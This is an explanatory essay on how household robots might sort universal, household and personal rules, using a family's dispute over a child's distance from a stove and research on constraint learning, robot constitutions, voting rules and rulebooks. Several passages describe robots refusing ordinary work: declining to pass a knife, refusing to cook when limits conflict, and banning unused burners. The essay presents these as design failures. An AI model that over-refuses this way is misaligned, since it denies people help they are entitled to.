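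A robot's builder can ask both questions about a rule. Would it still be wrong for the robot to do what the rule forbids if everyone in the house said it was fine? Would it be wrong in a house where nobody had made the rule? If the answer to both is yes, the rule may be universal. If not, the builder asks whose affairs it concerns. A rule about the whole home's affairs is a household rule, and a rule about one person's affairs is personal.

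Staying away from the stove is a prudential rule for a child because it protects the child. The robot controls the burner and could hurt someone else, so its rule about the stove is closer to "don't hit" than to "don't climb on the chair". But when Ben asks for a sharp knife to slice onions, the main risk is to Ben, who can accept it for himself.

### Three tests on six rules

The obvious alternatives to this authority test are tests of agreement and severity. Under the agreement test, a rule is universal if everyone in the household accepts it and personal otherwise. Under the severity test, a rule is universal if breaking it could seriously hurt someone. The table applies all three tests to Ana, Ben and Rosa, and supposes that Ben lets the child cut bananas with a sharp knife while the women don't.

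| Rule | Does everyone agree? | Could breaking it cause serious harm? | Would it hold if no authority had made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the burner off when the child is nearer than *d* | Not on *d*: personal | Yes: universal | Yes, but with no particular *d*: universal |
| Never hand the child a sharp knife | No: personal | Yes: universal | Yes: universal |
| Give medicine only to the person it is for | Yes: universal | Yes: universal | Yes: universal |
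| Knock at a closed bedroom door | Yes: universal | No: not universal | No, whoever is inside can waive it: personal |
| No vacuuming after nine | Yes: universal | No: not universal | No, the family can change it: household |
| Leave Rosa's sewing basket alone | No, only Rosa minds: personal | No: not universal | No, Rosa can waive it: personal |

Sorting rules by whether household members agree on them works worst. It makes the vacuuming rule permanent in every home because three people in one home like it, and it leaves the stove and knife rules to individual taste because one person is relaxed about them.

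Sorting rules by severity works for the dangerous ones, but it doesn't show who may change the others, since a low score fits a household rule and a personal one equally well. It can also be too strict. A robot that went by severity alone would refuse to pass Ben his onion knife, because the knife could injure him badly. Giving Rosa the wrong tablets could kill her, but so could withholding her heart tablets, so a blanket ban on handling medicine would cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Somebody also has to rate the severity, and the two countries' answers about the allergic guest suggest that this isn't simple.

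The authority test sorts all six rules in a way most families would probably accept. The bedroom door is the hardest to classify. Rosa can tell the robot to come in without knocking, so the rule is hers, but Ana and Ben can't give that permission for her. A personal rule gives little protection without a universal rule that nobody can waive another adult's personal rule. Personal rules also need an exception for emergencies. When Li and colleagues asked what a robot should do if a fire or a burst pipe threatened somebody in the bathroom, Americans rated barging in at 5.35 and knocking first at 4.32. Chinese respondents slightly preferred knocking, at 4.79 against 4.56. Overall, respondents were more willing to have the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe.

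### Weaknesses of the authority test

Under this test, the stove rule is universal, but its exact distance is not. Nobody thinks that 1.0 m would be right and 0.95 m wrong in every kitchen, whether or not an authority had chosen the figure. The number is partly conventional, like a speed limit, even though the reason for having one isn't. The rule can therefore be split into a universal part, which requires the burner to go off in time to prevent a burn, and a household part, which can require more distance than that.

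A more serious weakness is that the test only detects which rules people regard as moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that researchers sometimes go on to treat those judgements as true. Suppose a devout family believes that cooking pork is wrong, whoever permits it and wherever it happens. They would answer yes to both of the test's questions, and a robot that took those answers at face value would apply the ban in every other home.

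Berniūnas and colleagues asked people in several cultures about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants said that the act harmed nobody but still judged it as they would a moral violation. Shaun Nichols found that people judged a dinner guest who spits in his own water glass before drinking the same way, even if the hosts allow it. Royzman and colleagues repeated Nichols's experiment and asked directly about harm. 71% of their participants said that the other guests were negatively affected, so Nichols's participants may also have been thinking of harm. According to the encyclopedia, whether the harm-based account holds across cultures is an open question.

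A builder doesn't have to wait for psychologists to settle the question. In Turiel's account, such rules also rest on harm, injustice or a violation of rights, and the builder can require a reason of this kind before treating a rule as universal. Somebody should be able to name the injury and the person who would suffer it without having agreed to the risk. The pork rule then becomes a household rule, still fully protected in the home that holds it. This stricter test will exclude some rules that people consider absolute, and they will be unhappy to see those rules grouped with ones about vacuuming.

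A robot that worked out a rule's kind from how firmly people enforce it would go wrong near a stove, because people may enforce rules about danger less firmly than rules about hurting others. For *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016), observers filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Mothers used more physical interventions and direct commands, and gave way less often, when the child hit or bit somebody than when the child was in danger or making a mess.

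A robot that judged a rule's importance by how strongly parents insist on it would therefore rank "don't bite your brother" above "keep away from the edge of the stairs". Dahl gives reasons for the difference in insistence that are unrelated to the size of the danger. Parents can use gates and locks to prevent falls but not biting, and a child who touches a hot heater feels pain at once, whereas a child who bites does not. In one of Dahl's examples, a mother gives way by letting her child keep climbing on the couch while she holds the child's hand, which is similar to Rosa's exception at the stove.

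### When the whole family is lenient

Suppose the family next door also has a small child, and all three adults there are happy to fry with the child 0.2 m from the flame. Their demonstrations contain no sign of a stricter limit and nobody ever corrects the robot, so no learning method can learn one from their data.

Such homes may not be very rare. If one adult in five would accept 0.2 m, and adults lived together at random, all three adults would accept it in 0.8% of three-adult homes. But people who live together pick up each other's habits. If each further adult in a lenient person's home had an even chance of being lenient too, the figure would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. These rates are invented, but similarity within households would very likely raise the figure, so agreement among household members proves less when they are alike.

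Learning from each other can also make a lenient rule last. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulated agents that assume everyone around them mostly follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. The agents tolerate occasional violations, so one person's lapse would not erase a rule. In the simulations, norms survived even when newcomers gradually replaced the experienced agents. This is useful when the norm is good, but in the house next door it would mean that a replacement robot learned the 0.2 m limit from the family just as the old one had.

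### Shared bans and private preferences

The multi-objective constraint inference of Shah and colleagues, which learns one set of bans for everybody and separate preferences for each type of person, comes close to the agreement test in algorithmic form. The likelihood of a recording ξ is

P(ξ) = Σₖ πₖ × exp(wₖ · φ(ξ)) / Z(C, wₖ), if ξ contains nothing in C

P(ξ) = 0, if it does

Here C is the set of shared bans, and πₖ is the share of recordings from type k. The vector φ(ξ) counts features of the recording, such as minutes of cooking, and wₖ measures how much type k likes or dislikes each one. Within a type, this is the maximum-entropy model that pooled learners use, with weights specific to that type and bans common to all types.

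If the method knew who made each recording, it could fit each type's weights directly, and if it knew the weights, it could work out who made each recording. It knows neither, so it uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between the two. It starts with no bans, random weights and equal shares, and lists every situation that appears in no recording. Then it repeats these steps until the fit stops improving:

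1. For each recording, it calculates the probability that each type produced it, given the current weights and bans.
2. It sets each type's share to the average of those probabilities.
3. It adjusts each type's weights so that the model's behaviour better matches the recordings, counting a recording more heavily the more probably it belongs to that type.
4. It tries banning each situation on the list and keeps the ban that raises the likelihood most. It goes on adding bans until the next one would raise the likelihood by less than a set threshold.

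In the kitchen, suppose both types currently give dinner a weight of 2, but the cautious type gives cooking with the child between 0.5 and 1.0 m away a weight of −5, while the relaxed type gives it 0. Continuing to cook then scores −3 for the cautious type and 2 for the relaxed type, and turning the burner off scores 0 for both. The cautious type turns it off 95% of the time and the relaxed type 12% of the time. If the two types have equal shares, the probability that a recording came from the cautious type is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or 89%, when somebody turns the burner off, and 5% when somebody continues to cook.

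Ana loses her rule at step 4. Ben's recordings keep those distances off the list of candidate bans, so only the −5 weight can represent her limit. Because her recordings never show cooking in that band, each round of training lowers the weight a little, but it stays finite. If a holiday meal raises the weight on dinner from 2 to 6, continuing to cook scores 6 − 5 = 1, which is more than turning the burner off scores, so the robot keeps frying.

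The published results don't test this, because the grass-lovers and rock-lovers in the grid world obey the same bans. Shah and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the true bans and the inferred ones. On a 5-by-5 grid with yes-or-no bans, one wrong cell gives an error of 0.04.

| Method | Error in the bans | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective constraint inference | 0.027 | 0.69 |
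| Maximum-likelihood constraint inference | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 8.90 |

An error of 0.25 is equivalent to about six wrong cells out of 25, so the improvement over the two older methods, which were built for a single kind of demonstrator, is large. Most of this advantage seems to come from something other than sorting people into types. In the paper's comparison, the error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 with one, and the standard deviations (0.0324 and 0.0376) were about ten times that difference. One possible reason for the advantage is that the new method learns what people want, whereas the maximum-likelihood method has to know it in advance. Using two types did reliably improve how well the model explained the recordings, but only by a tiny amount.

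The method also banned several ordinary cells that neither type had visited, as other learners can when something is missing from the recordings. If a family had never used the back left burner, its robot might refuse to use it. The builder can raise the threshold in step 4 to reduce false bans, but this risks missing real ones. Shah and colleagues call the threshold perhaps the most critical setting. The builder also has to choose the number of types beforehand, as in Qiao and colleagues' method.

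For a home, the method's output amounts to a first draft of its household rules and personal preferences, but it contains no universal rules. Its shared bans cover only what nobody in the data did, so in the lenient house they leave out the distances that matter.

### Where universal rules can come from

If a universal rule has to hold even when the whole family would drop it, it can't depend on the family's consent, so someone outside the home has to write it. Owners probably wouldn't write such a rule anyway. When Li and colleagues asked whether a robot that had seen an accident should give evidence to an investigator, respondents preferred a robot that did so only on the owner's instructions (5.40) to one that always told the truth (4.71).

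ISO 13482, the international safety standard for robots in homes, covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Published in 2014 as *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, it sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and the information that comes with the robot. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval stage as a final draft by mid-2026 and also covers professional and commercial uses.

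Neither edition looks likely to settle the family's argument. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the update covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different scenarios of use, but it sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement. The policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues in the article that this is a problem. A maker that follows the standard would presumably have to list a child near a lit burner as a hazard, but it would still have to choose the distance itself.

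In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used AI models to write safety rules from photographs. They call their rules a constitution, a plain-language list placed before every request to the AI model that runs the robot. A model looked at an ordinary photograph taken by a robot or a person doing chores and proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change. The model then described situations that fitted the new picture, instructions that would be good or bad in each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Another program merged the rules, skipping any that repeated or conflicted with those already in the list.

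The researchers also built a test set called ASIMOV, partly from these pictures and partly from 338,265 injury cases that American hospitals reported in 2023. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Given a constitution, the model Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised the violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first. The best result with a generated constitution matched people's judgements on 84.3% of the questions, better than with human-written constitutions or none. About one answer in six was still wrong, which is far too many for a constitution to be the only safeguard protecting a child from fire.

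Exceptions are hard to foresee when writing such rules. A robot that took "may not injure a human being" literally would refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had a model invent a situation that breaks each rule, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat. This raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The medicine rule would need the same revision before it could cover Rosa's heart tablets.

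The researchers hold that rules must suit local law and culture, so the paper does not offer a universal constitution. They point out that a factory may want robots to freeze when people come near, while a hospital needs them to work close to people. They expect users to add and remove rules, and they restrict the published constitutions to research. But if users can remove any rule, no rule is guaranteed to protect a child, so a builder who used this method would have to lock some of them. The paper suggests one way to do this, a separate and protected "safety brain" that would act as a shield, but the researchers did not build it.

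The generated rules share a gap with the ISO standard. One of them tells the robot to avoid swinging its arm at high speed near any person, without defining "near". For the stove, a builder could fill the gap with quantities that don't depend on anybody's attitude to risk:

least distance = child's speed × time the robot needs to turn the burner off + camera error

For a child walking at one metre a second, a robot that needs 0.3 seconds and a camera error of 0.1 m, the formula gives a minimum distance of 0.4 m. Everyone's limit for a child standing alone is above that, so the family may settle the disagreement between Ana, Ben and Rosa for itself. With a slower robot that needs 0.8 seconds, the minimum is 0.9 m, and Ben's 0.5 m and Rosa's 0.8 m would both be too short in any home. Rosa's 0.2 m is below both minimums, and whether holding the child's hand makes up for that depends on how fast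 the child could still lunge at the pan. The formula covers contact with the flame but not with a hot pan, and a running child would need a larger figure.

A rule written elsewhere also has to be matched to the right people and objects in each kitchen. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, show how to do this for a robot in a shop. Their rules mention only roles, as in "a buyer must pay with cash", and a separate table lists who the buyer is and what counts as paying in a particular shop. The same rule then works in any shop. A universal stove rule could likewise refer to "a child" and "a lit burner", and each household would fill in the table. The family would be supplying facts instead of opinions, which gives them much less power over the rule, but still some. If nobody enters a visiting toddler as a child, the rule won't protect that toddler, so the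 robot should probably treat any small person it doesn't recognise as a child.

### Personalising inside fixed constraints

A robot can still adapt to people within fixed rules. In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) designed a planner on this principle and tried it on a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. For each bite, the robot has to make choices such as where to put the plate, how to bend its arm and which sauce to use. Engineers supply fixed constraints, for example that the arm must not hit anything, and many combinations of choices usually satisfy them all. The robot then adds constraints it has learned about the user, perhaps that the arm must not block the television, and looks for a combination that satisfies both sets.

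Adding a learned constraint to the fixed ones can remove options but never create one. If the engineers fix a minimum distance of 0.4 m, a learned constraint can raise it to 1.0 m for Ana or 0.5 m for Ben, but nothing the uncle teaches can lower it to 0.1 m. Even while it is still learning, the robot picks only from options that the fixed constraints allow. Among these, it deliberately tries ones it is unsure the user will like, because it learns most from the user's answers to them.

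In a web study, 60 people went through five imaginary meals and compared this robot's choices with those of a version that didn't adapt. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the adapted choices. Their tastes varied widely, with 29 different sequences of dipping sauce among them. The method also worked in a test with one participant and a real feeding robot, which moved the plate and a new drink so that its arm wouldn't block the person's view. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's safety depends on the engineers' constraints being correct.

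A simulation in the paper's appendix is more relevant to Ana. A cooking robot had to serve meals when there were often too few ingredients to meet the user's preferences, but always enough to make some meal. When the learned constraints were impossible to satisfy, one version of the robot dropped them and planned again, while another kept them.

| Version | Meals served | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
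| Drops the learned constraints if necessary | 100% | 21% |
| Never drops them | 31% | 95% |
| Never learns any | 100% | 0% |

For ketchup, the version that drops preferences it can't meet is clearly better, because people would rather have dinner with the wrong sauce than no dinner. Silver and colleagues also suggest that the robot could tell the user it can't meet their preferences and let them choose whether to go ahead. But the planner has only two layers, fixed and learned, and Ana's 1.0 m limit would be in the learned one. In a narrow kitchen where the child is always within a metre of the stove, the robot would be unable to meet her limit, so it would drop it and cook at the engineers' 0.4 m.

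Making her stove limit a household rule places it between the universal and personal rules. The family can change it, unlike the engineers' constraints, but the planner can't discard it just because dinner would otherwise be late. The robot still needs an order for consulting the layers while it cooks, and something to do when the household rules leave it no way to cook. In the simulation, the version that never relaxed its rules served fewer than a third of its meals, so a family that makes the stove limit a household rule should expect the robot to leave some dinners uncooked.

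## Choosing which limit the robot enforces

A family needs a single number to make the stove limit a household rule. But when nobody is holding the child's hand, Ana's limit is 1.0 m, Rosa's is 0.8 m and Ben's is 0.5 m.

On current evidence, the builder shouldn't leave the choice of limit to the AI model that runs the robot. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in 750 scored episodes of simulated household life. All the leading models did worst in the episodes designed around several people, especially when they had to reconcile residents' competing requests. The designers also gave each episode a single appropriate outcome, whereas Ana and Ben disagree about which outcome is appropriate. With a fixed rule, they would at least know beforehand what the robot will do.

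### Five ways to pick a number

| Rule | Limit | Limit if Ana claims to want 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest person's limit | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Most lenient person's limit | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Mean | 0.77 m | 1.1 m |
| Median | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Limit of whoever is in charge | 1.0, 0.5 or 0.8 m | 2.0, 0.5 or 0.8 m |

Enforcing the most lenient limit repeats what a pooled learner does with demonstrations, and it lets the least cautious adult decide for a child who could get burned. Enforcing the mean is a compromise, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Ana wants 1.0 m, and the mean is 0.77 m. If she claims 2.0 m, the mean rises to 1.1 m, and if she claims 1.7 m, it rises to exactly 1.0 m. She could also exaggerate without saying anything, by turning the burner off early whenever the robot is recording.

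The median is the middle value when the limits are in order, here Rosa's 0.8 m. Ana can't gain by misstating her limit. Any claim above 0.8 m leaves the median unchanged, and a claim of 0.6 m would lower it to 0.6 m, further from what she wants. Ben can't gain either, because he wants a lower limit and a false claim could only raise the median. Rosa already has the limit she wants.

This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules give people no reason to lie in that case. If a rule uses only people's favourite values and treats everyone alike, it must be a median of those values and some fixed extra ones, known as phantoms. With two phantoms at a very large distance, the median of all five numbers is the strictest person's limit. "Strictest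 wins" is also safe from deliberate exaggeration, because if Ana claims 2.0 m she gets 2.0 m, twice what she wants. However, it is vulnerable to honest errors. If the robot misreads Ana's limit as 2.0 m, that limit applies to the whole family, whereas the median stays at 0.8 m.

Preferences about a stove may not always be single-peaked. Ben might like 0.5 m best but prefer 2.0 m to 0.8 m, because he thinks that if the robot is going to keep interrupting dinner, the family may as well keep the child out of the kitchen altogether. He would then have a reason to misstate his limit.

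With only two adults, any value from Ben's 0.5 m to Ana's 1.0 m is a median. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, 0.75 m, but this is the same as the mean, so Ana could get her 1.0 m by claiming 1.5 m. The builder can prevent this by adding a phantom vote for the 3 feet (0.91 m) that fire-safety organisations recommend. The median of 0.5, 0.91 and 1.0 m is 0.91 m, and neither parent can get a limit they prefer by exaggerating. But the builder has then chosen the limit, so the family should know about the extra vote.

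The median also doesn't reflect what each person has at stake. Two relaxed adults can outvote a worried one, and if all three adults accept 0.2 m, the median is 0.2 m. Whichever rule the family uses, the robot should raise any result below the universal minimum to that minimum, which was 0.4 m for the faster robot and 0.9 m for the slower one.

Until the family agrees on a limit, a sensible default is for the robot to enforce the strictest one it has been taught. Some dinners will be late if that limit is too strict, but that is less serious than the burn the child could get if the limit were too loose.

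### Following whoever is in charge

Some families will prefer the robot to enforce the limit of whichever adult is looking after the stove. Ana, Ben and Rosa can then each keep their own limit, provided the robot knows who is in charge. This causes problems when one adult hands over to another. Suppose Ben is frying with the child 0.7 m away and Ana takes over. The child hasn't moved but is now 0.3 m inside Ana's limit. If Ben takes over from Ana instead, the robot might relight a burner that it had turned off for safety, with the child still 0.7 m away.

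A sudden change of limit is more dangerous if the robot is carrying something hot. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot that updates a constraint too late may have no safe response left. They cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to about 5 degrees. A child walking at one metre a second covers 14 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds, so the robot must begin stopping sooner.

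The builder can make the handover a separate step. When Ana offers to take over, the robot puts down anything hot and applies the stricter of the two limits until she confirms that she is in charge. It then applies only her limit. If that limit is looser, the robot should leave the burner off until somebody asks the robot to light it. This will sometimes delay Ben's dinner, but it keeps the robot from relighting a flame beside a child just because the adults swapped places.

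### Two hard cases for "strictest wins"

Limits can pile up until the robot can't cook. Suppose the child sits at a small table 1.4 m from the burner, and the robot, whose body is 0.5 m deep, has to stand between them. The adults have different worries:

- Ana wants the burner off when the child is nearer than 1.0 m.
- Ben wants the robot's body at least 0.5 m from the flame, because hot fat has already damaged its casing.
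- Rosa wants the robot's body at least 0.6 m from the child, in case it falls over.

The child is far enough away to satisfy Ana's limit. Ben's limit alone would leave the robot 0.4 m to spare, and Rosa's alone would leave 0.3 m. Together, those two limits need 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 m, 0.2 m more than the kitchen has. Each person's limit is the strictest of its kind, so the robot enforces all three and does not cook. If this happens every evening, somebody will probably switch the robot off and cook without it, and then none of the limits will protect the child.

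In the other case, the limits can't be ranked by strictness, because each forbids what the other requires. Ana wants the kitchen door shut during cooking to keep the child out, while Ben wants it open so that he can see the child in the hall. A half-open door would be worse than either, since it lets the child in and still blocks part of Ben's view. The preferences aren't single-peaked, so choosing the median doesn't help either.

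The best answer may be one that neither parent proposed, such as a safety gate in the open doorway, which keeps the child out and lets Ben see into the hall. The robot can find such answers only if it records the purpose of each rule ("the child can't get in", "an adult can see the child") as well as the position of the door. If there is no gate, the robot still has to choose between the two parents' rules.

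### Planning under several possible rules

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about events over time. Besides the usual signs for "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has operators such as these:

- **G** p: p holds at every moment
- **F** p: p holds at some moment
- p **U** q: p holds until q becomes true, which it eventually does

Ana's rule is **G**(near(1.0) → off), where near(1.0) means the child is less than 1.0 m away and off means the robot has commanded the burner to turn off.

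Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, consider a robot with several candidate rules of this kind, each with some probability of being right. They propose four criteria for choosing the robot's behaviour. To apply them to the family, suppose each person's rule is weighted by how often they cook: 0.6 for Ben, 0.25 for Rosa and 0.15 for Ana. Suppose also that Rosa agrees with Ana about the door only when there is hot oil on the stove, as there is tonight.

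| Criterion | What the robot aims for | Stove limit | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the rule with the greatest weight | 0.5 m | open |
| Maximum coverage | Satisfy as many rules as possible | 1.0 m | shut |
| Minimum regret | Satisfy rules with the greatest total weight | 1.0 m | open |
| Chance constrained | Drop the least likely rules, then minimise regret | 0.8 m | open |

Minimum regret scores each limit by adding the weights of the rules it satisfies and subtracting the weights of the rules it breaks. A limit of 1.0 m satisfies everyone and scores 1. A limit of 0.8 m scores 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and 0.5 m scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For the chance-constrained criterion, the builder sets a tolerated chance of failure, δ. The robot adds rules, starting with the most likely, until their weights total at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.2, Ben's and Rosa's rules reach 0.85, so the robot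 drops Ana's. With δ = 0.1, it would have to keep hers too, making the limit 1.0 m.

Distance limits are nested, so a robot that keeps to Ana's limit also keeps to the other two. Maximum coverage and minimum regret therefore always select the strictest limit, as long as the robot can satisfy it. They give different results for the door because shutting it satisfies two rules with a total weight of 0.4, while opening it satisfies one rule with a weight of 0.6.

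The weights work poorly when several people are involved. In the original method, a weight is the chance that a rule is the one the teacher had in mind. Ana and Ben both mean what they say, so the weight instead measures how much each person's opinion counts. Basing it on cooking time favours Ben for the same poor reason that pooling does. Shah, Li and Shah suggest maximum coverage when the rules come from different experts. But that criterion counts rules rather than people, so Ben could win the argument about the door by splitting his one rule into three. A builder who uses it should give each person one vote per question.

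Shah, Li and Shah tested three of the criteria on a robot that learned to set a table from 30 demonstrations. The true rule required the robot to stack two plates and a bowl in a certain order, but it was only the fourth most likely of the robot's 25 candidate rules.

| Criterion | Rules considered | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders of placing the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
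| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |

Following only the most likely rule led to a violation in about half the runs. Keeping only three or four rules prevented nearly all violations and left the robot more ways to do the task. This is a strong reason to keep more than one rule. But the experiment had one true rule, so it shows how to handle uncertainty about what one teacher wants rather than disagreement between several teachers.

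Later work addresses some of the method's problems. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, warn that a robot that tries to satisfy many candidate rules may over-constrain its task, as the combined limits do in the small kitchen. Their robot narrows the candidates by carrying out the version of the task it is least sure about and asking the teacher whether it was acceptable. This is reasonable with forks and bowls, but with a lit burner the robot should describe the uncertain case instead of trying it.

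Another problem arises if a candidate rule includes the task as well as the limit, as in **G**(near(1.0) → off) ∧ **F** dinner. In a kitchen where the child is always 0.9 m from the stove, no behaviour satisfies Ana's whole formula, so the robot gains nothing by respecting her limit and cooks at 0.9 m. The builder can avoid this by keeping safety rules separate from goals. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) do so from the start in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. Their program learns a task from demonstrations as a network of permitted steps, and checks throughout that the network contains no unsafe sequence. After that, it weighs the user's preferences against the use of resources such as energy, and returns a range of plans in which neither aim can be improved without worsening the other. The designers have to supply the safety rules, so Ana's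 limit is protected in this way only if someone includes it.

### Putting the rules in order

Rulebooks suit the family's problem better, because they specify what to do when a robot has to break a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules in which one rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or two can be left unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less.

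For a dinner that takes 20 minutes to cook, the options for the door might score as follows.

| Option | Minutes in which the child can get in | Minutes in which no adult can see the child |
|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 0 | 20 |
| Door open | 20 | 0 |
| Door half open | 20 | 10 |
| Gate in the open doorway | 0 | 0 |

Even if the family doesn't rank the two rules, the gate is better than every other option, and the open door is better than the half-open one. Without a gate, both "shut" and "open" are acceptable under the rulebook, which accurately reflects the family's disagreement. The family can settle it by ranking one rule above the other, or by ranking them equally and adding the scores with agreed weights.

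Somebody has to decide which limit ranks higher, because planning software usually needs a complete order of rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the fact that any rulebook can be turned into a complete order without contradicting its existing priorities. The planner then works down the list, keeping at each level only the plans that violate that rule least. This is convenient for an engineer, but if the family hasn't ranked Ana's rule against Ben's, the software will contain a ranking they never chose.

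Strict priority can also be too rigid, because one centimetre of violation at a higher level outweighs any amount of violation at a lower one. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it. In the paper's example, a car passes pedestrians on a pavement. If it keeps its speed, the chance of a collision is 0.1%. If it slows down gently, some pedestrians think it is giving way and step out, which raises the chance to 1%, although the impact would be slower. Keeping speed is best if the tolerated chance is 0.1%, but if it is lower, the car has to brake hard or move over. A kitchen robot also needs to model how people react to its movements, because a child may come closer when the robot steps back from the stove.

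A rulebook alone doesn't ensure that the robot will serve dinner in the small kitchen. If "serve dinner" ranks last, the robot will always refuse to cook there, because refusing satisfies every rule above it. If the family instead ranks dinner above Ben's rule about the casing but below Rosa's about the child, the robot stands 0.6 m from the child and 0.3 m from the flame, and breaks only Ben's rule, by 0.2 m. Dinner's place in the order therefore matters as much as the limits, and the builder should ask the family about it directly.

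Rulebooks also let a builder merge rules from different sources, such as an international set and each country's own. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse an existing strict preference between outcomes: adding a missing priority, combining rules of equal rank into one suitable score, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule at the top or in the middle can reverse one. If a family adds its rules below a maker's universal rules, the additions can't reverse a preference that the universal rules have settled. However, a new family rule can reverse preferences set by the family's other rules. For example, a rule about the door, placed above the one about dinner, can change which dinners the robot will cook, so the builder has to recheck everything below the new rule.

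The order can also hide questionable choices. In one of the nuTonomy simulations, a car couldn't avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed. A family might want to know whether their robot's maker has given its own liability similar priority. They would also need help managing a long list of rules. Censi and colleagues were using about 15 rules and estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups.

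Most later uses still concern driving. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a set of driving tests in which priorities can depend on the situation. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above staying in its lane. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys rules with layers of exceptions, such as a ban on crossing a solid line except to cautiously pass a stalled vehicle. Rosa's exception for a child whose hand she is holding has the same structure.

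### The stove rule in layers

The family can now write its stove rule as a formula with three layers. If the family uses the median, the limit is 0.8 m when nobody is holding the child's hand. When somebody is, the members' limits are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 m, so the median is 0.5 m. Ana keeps her own 1.0 m limit for meals that the robot cooks for her.

- Universal: **G**(near(0.4) → off)
- Household: **G**((near(0.8) ∧ ¬held) → off) ∧ **G**((near(0.5) ∧ held) → off)
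- Personal: **G**((near(1.0) ∧ forAna) → off)

The full rule joins the layers with "and", so a lower layer can tighten the limit but never loosen it. The burner turns off at 0.8 m when the robot cooks for Ben and nobody is holding the child's hand, and at 1.0 m when the robot cooks for Ana. A personal rule of 0.5 m for Ben would have no effect in the first case, and Rosa's 0.2 m never has any effect. Rosa may object that her exception has almost disappeared, but she can still argue for a smaller household limit, as low as 0.4 m, when somebody is holding the child's hand.

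The planner, rather than the shield, should handle "serve dinner", written **F** dinner ("eventually dinner"). A shield can check each action against a **G** ("always") rule because the robot breaks such a rule at an identifiable moment. It can't check **F** dinner this way, because however late dinner is, the robot could still serve it later.

### When the robot can't keep every rule

The three layers above never conflict, because turning the burner off satisfies them all. Conflicts appear when the home has other rules as well. The robot's response should then depend on whether it has started cooking. Before cooking, it can always decline, so it should never begin a plan that breaks a universal or household rule. It should tell the family which rules clash and by how much, for example that the kitchen is 0.2 m too short, and let them change a household rule or move the child's table. Silver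 and colleagues' feeding and cooking planner, by contrast, could drop learned constraints to get a meal served.

Declining a task is no longer enough once the robot is holding something hot. Suppose it is carrying a pot of boiling water to the sink when the child runs in and stops 0.6 m away. A universal rule forbids spilling hot water near a child, a household rule forbids holding a hot pot within 0.8 m of a child, and Ana has a personal rule against putting hot pots on her wooden counter.

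| Response | Universal: hot water spilled near the child | Household: time holding the pot too close | Personal: damage to Ana's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop dead and hold the pot | likely | until the child leaves | none |
| Put the pot at the back of the counter | none | 1 second | scorch mark |
| Carry on to the sink | none | 3 seconds | none |

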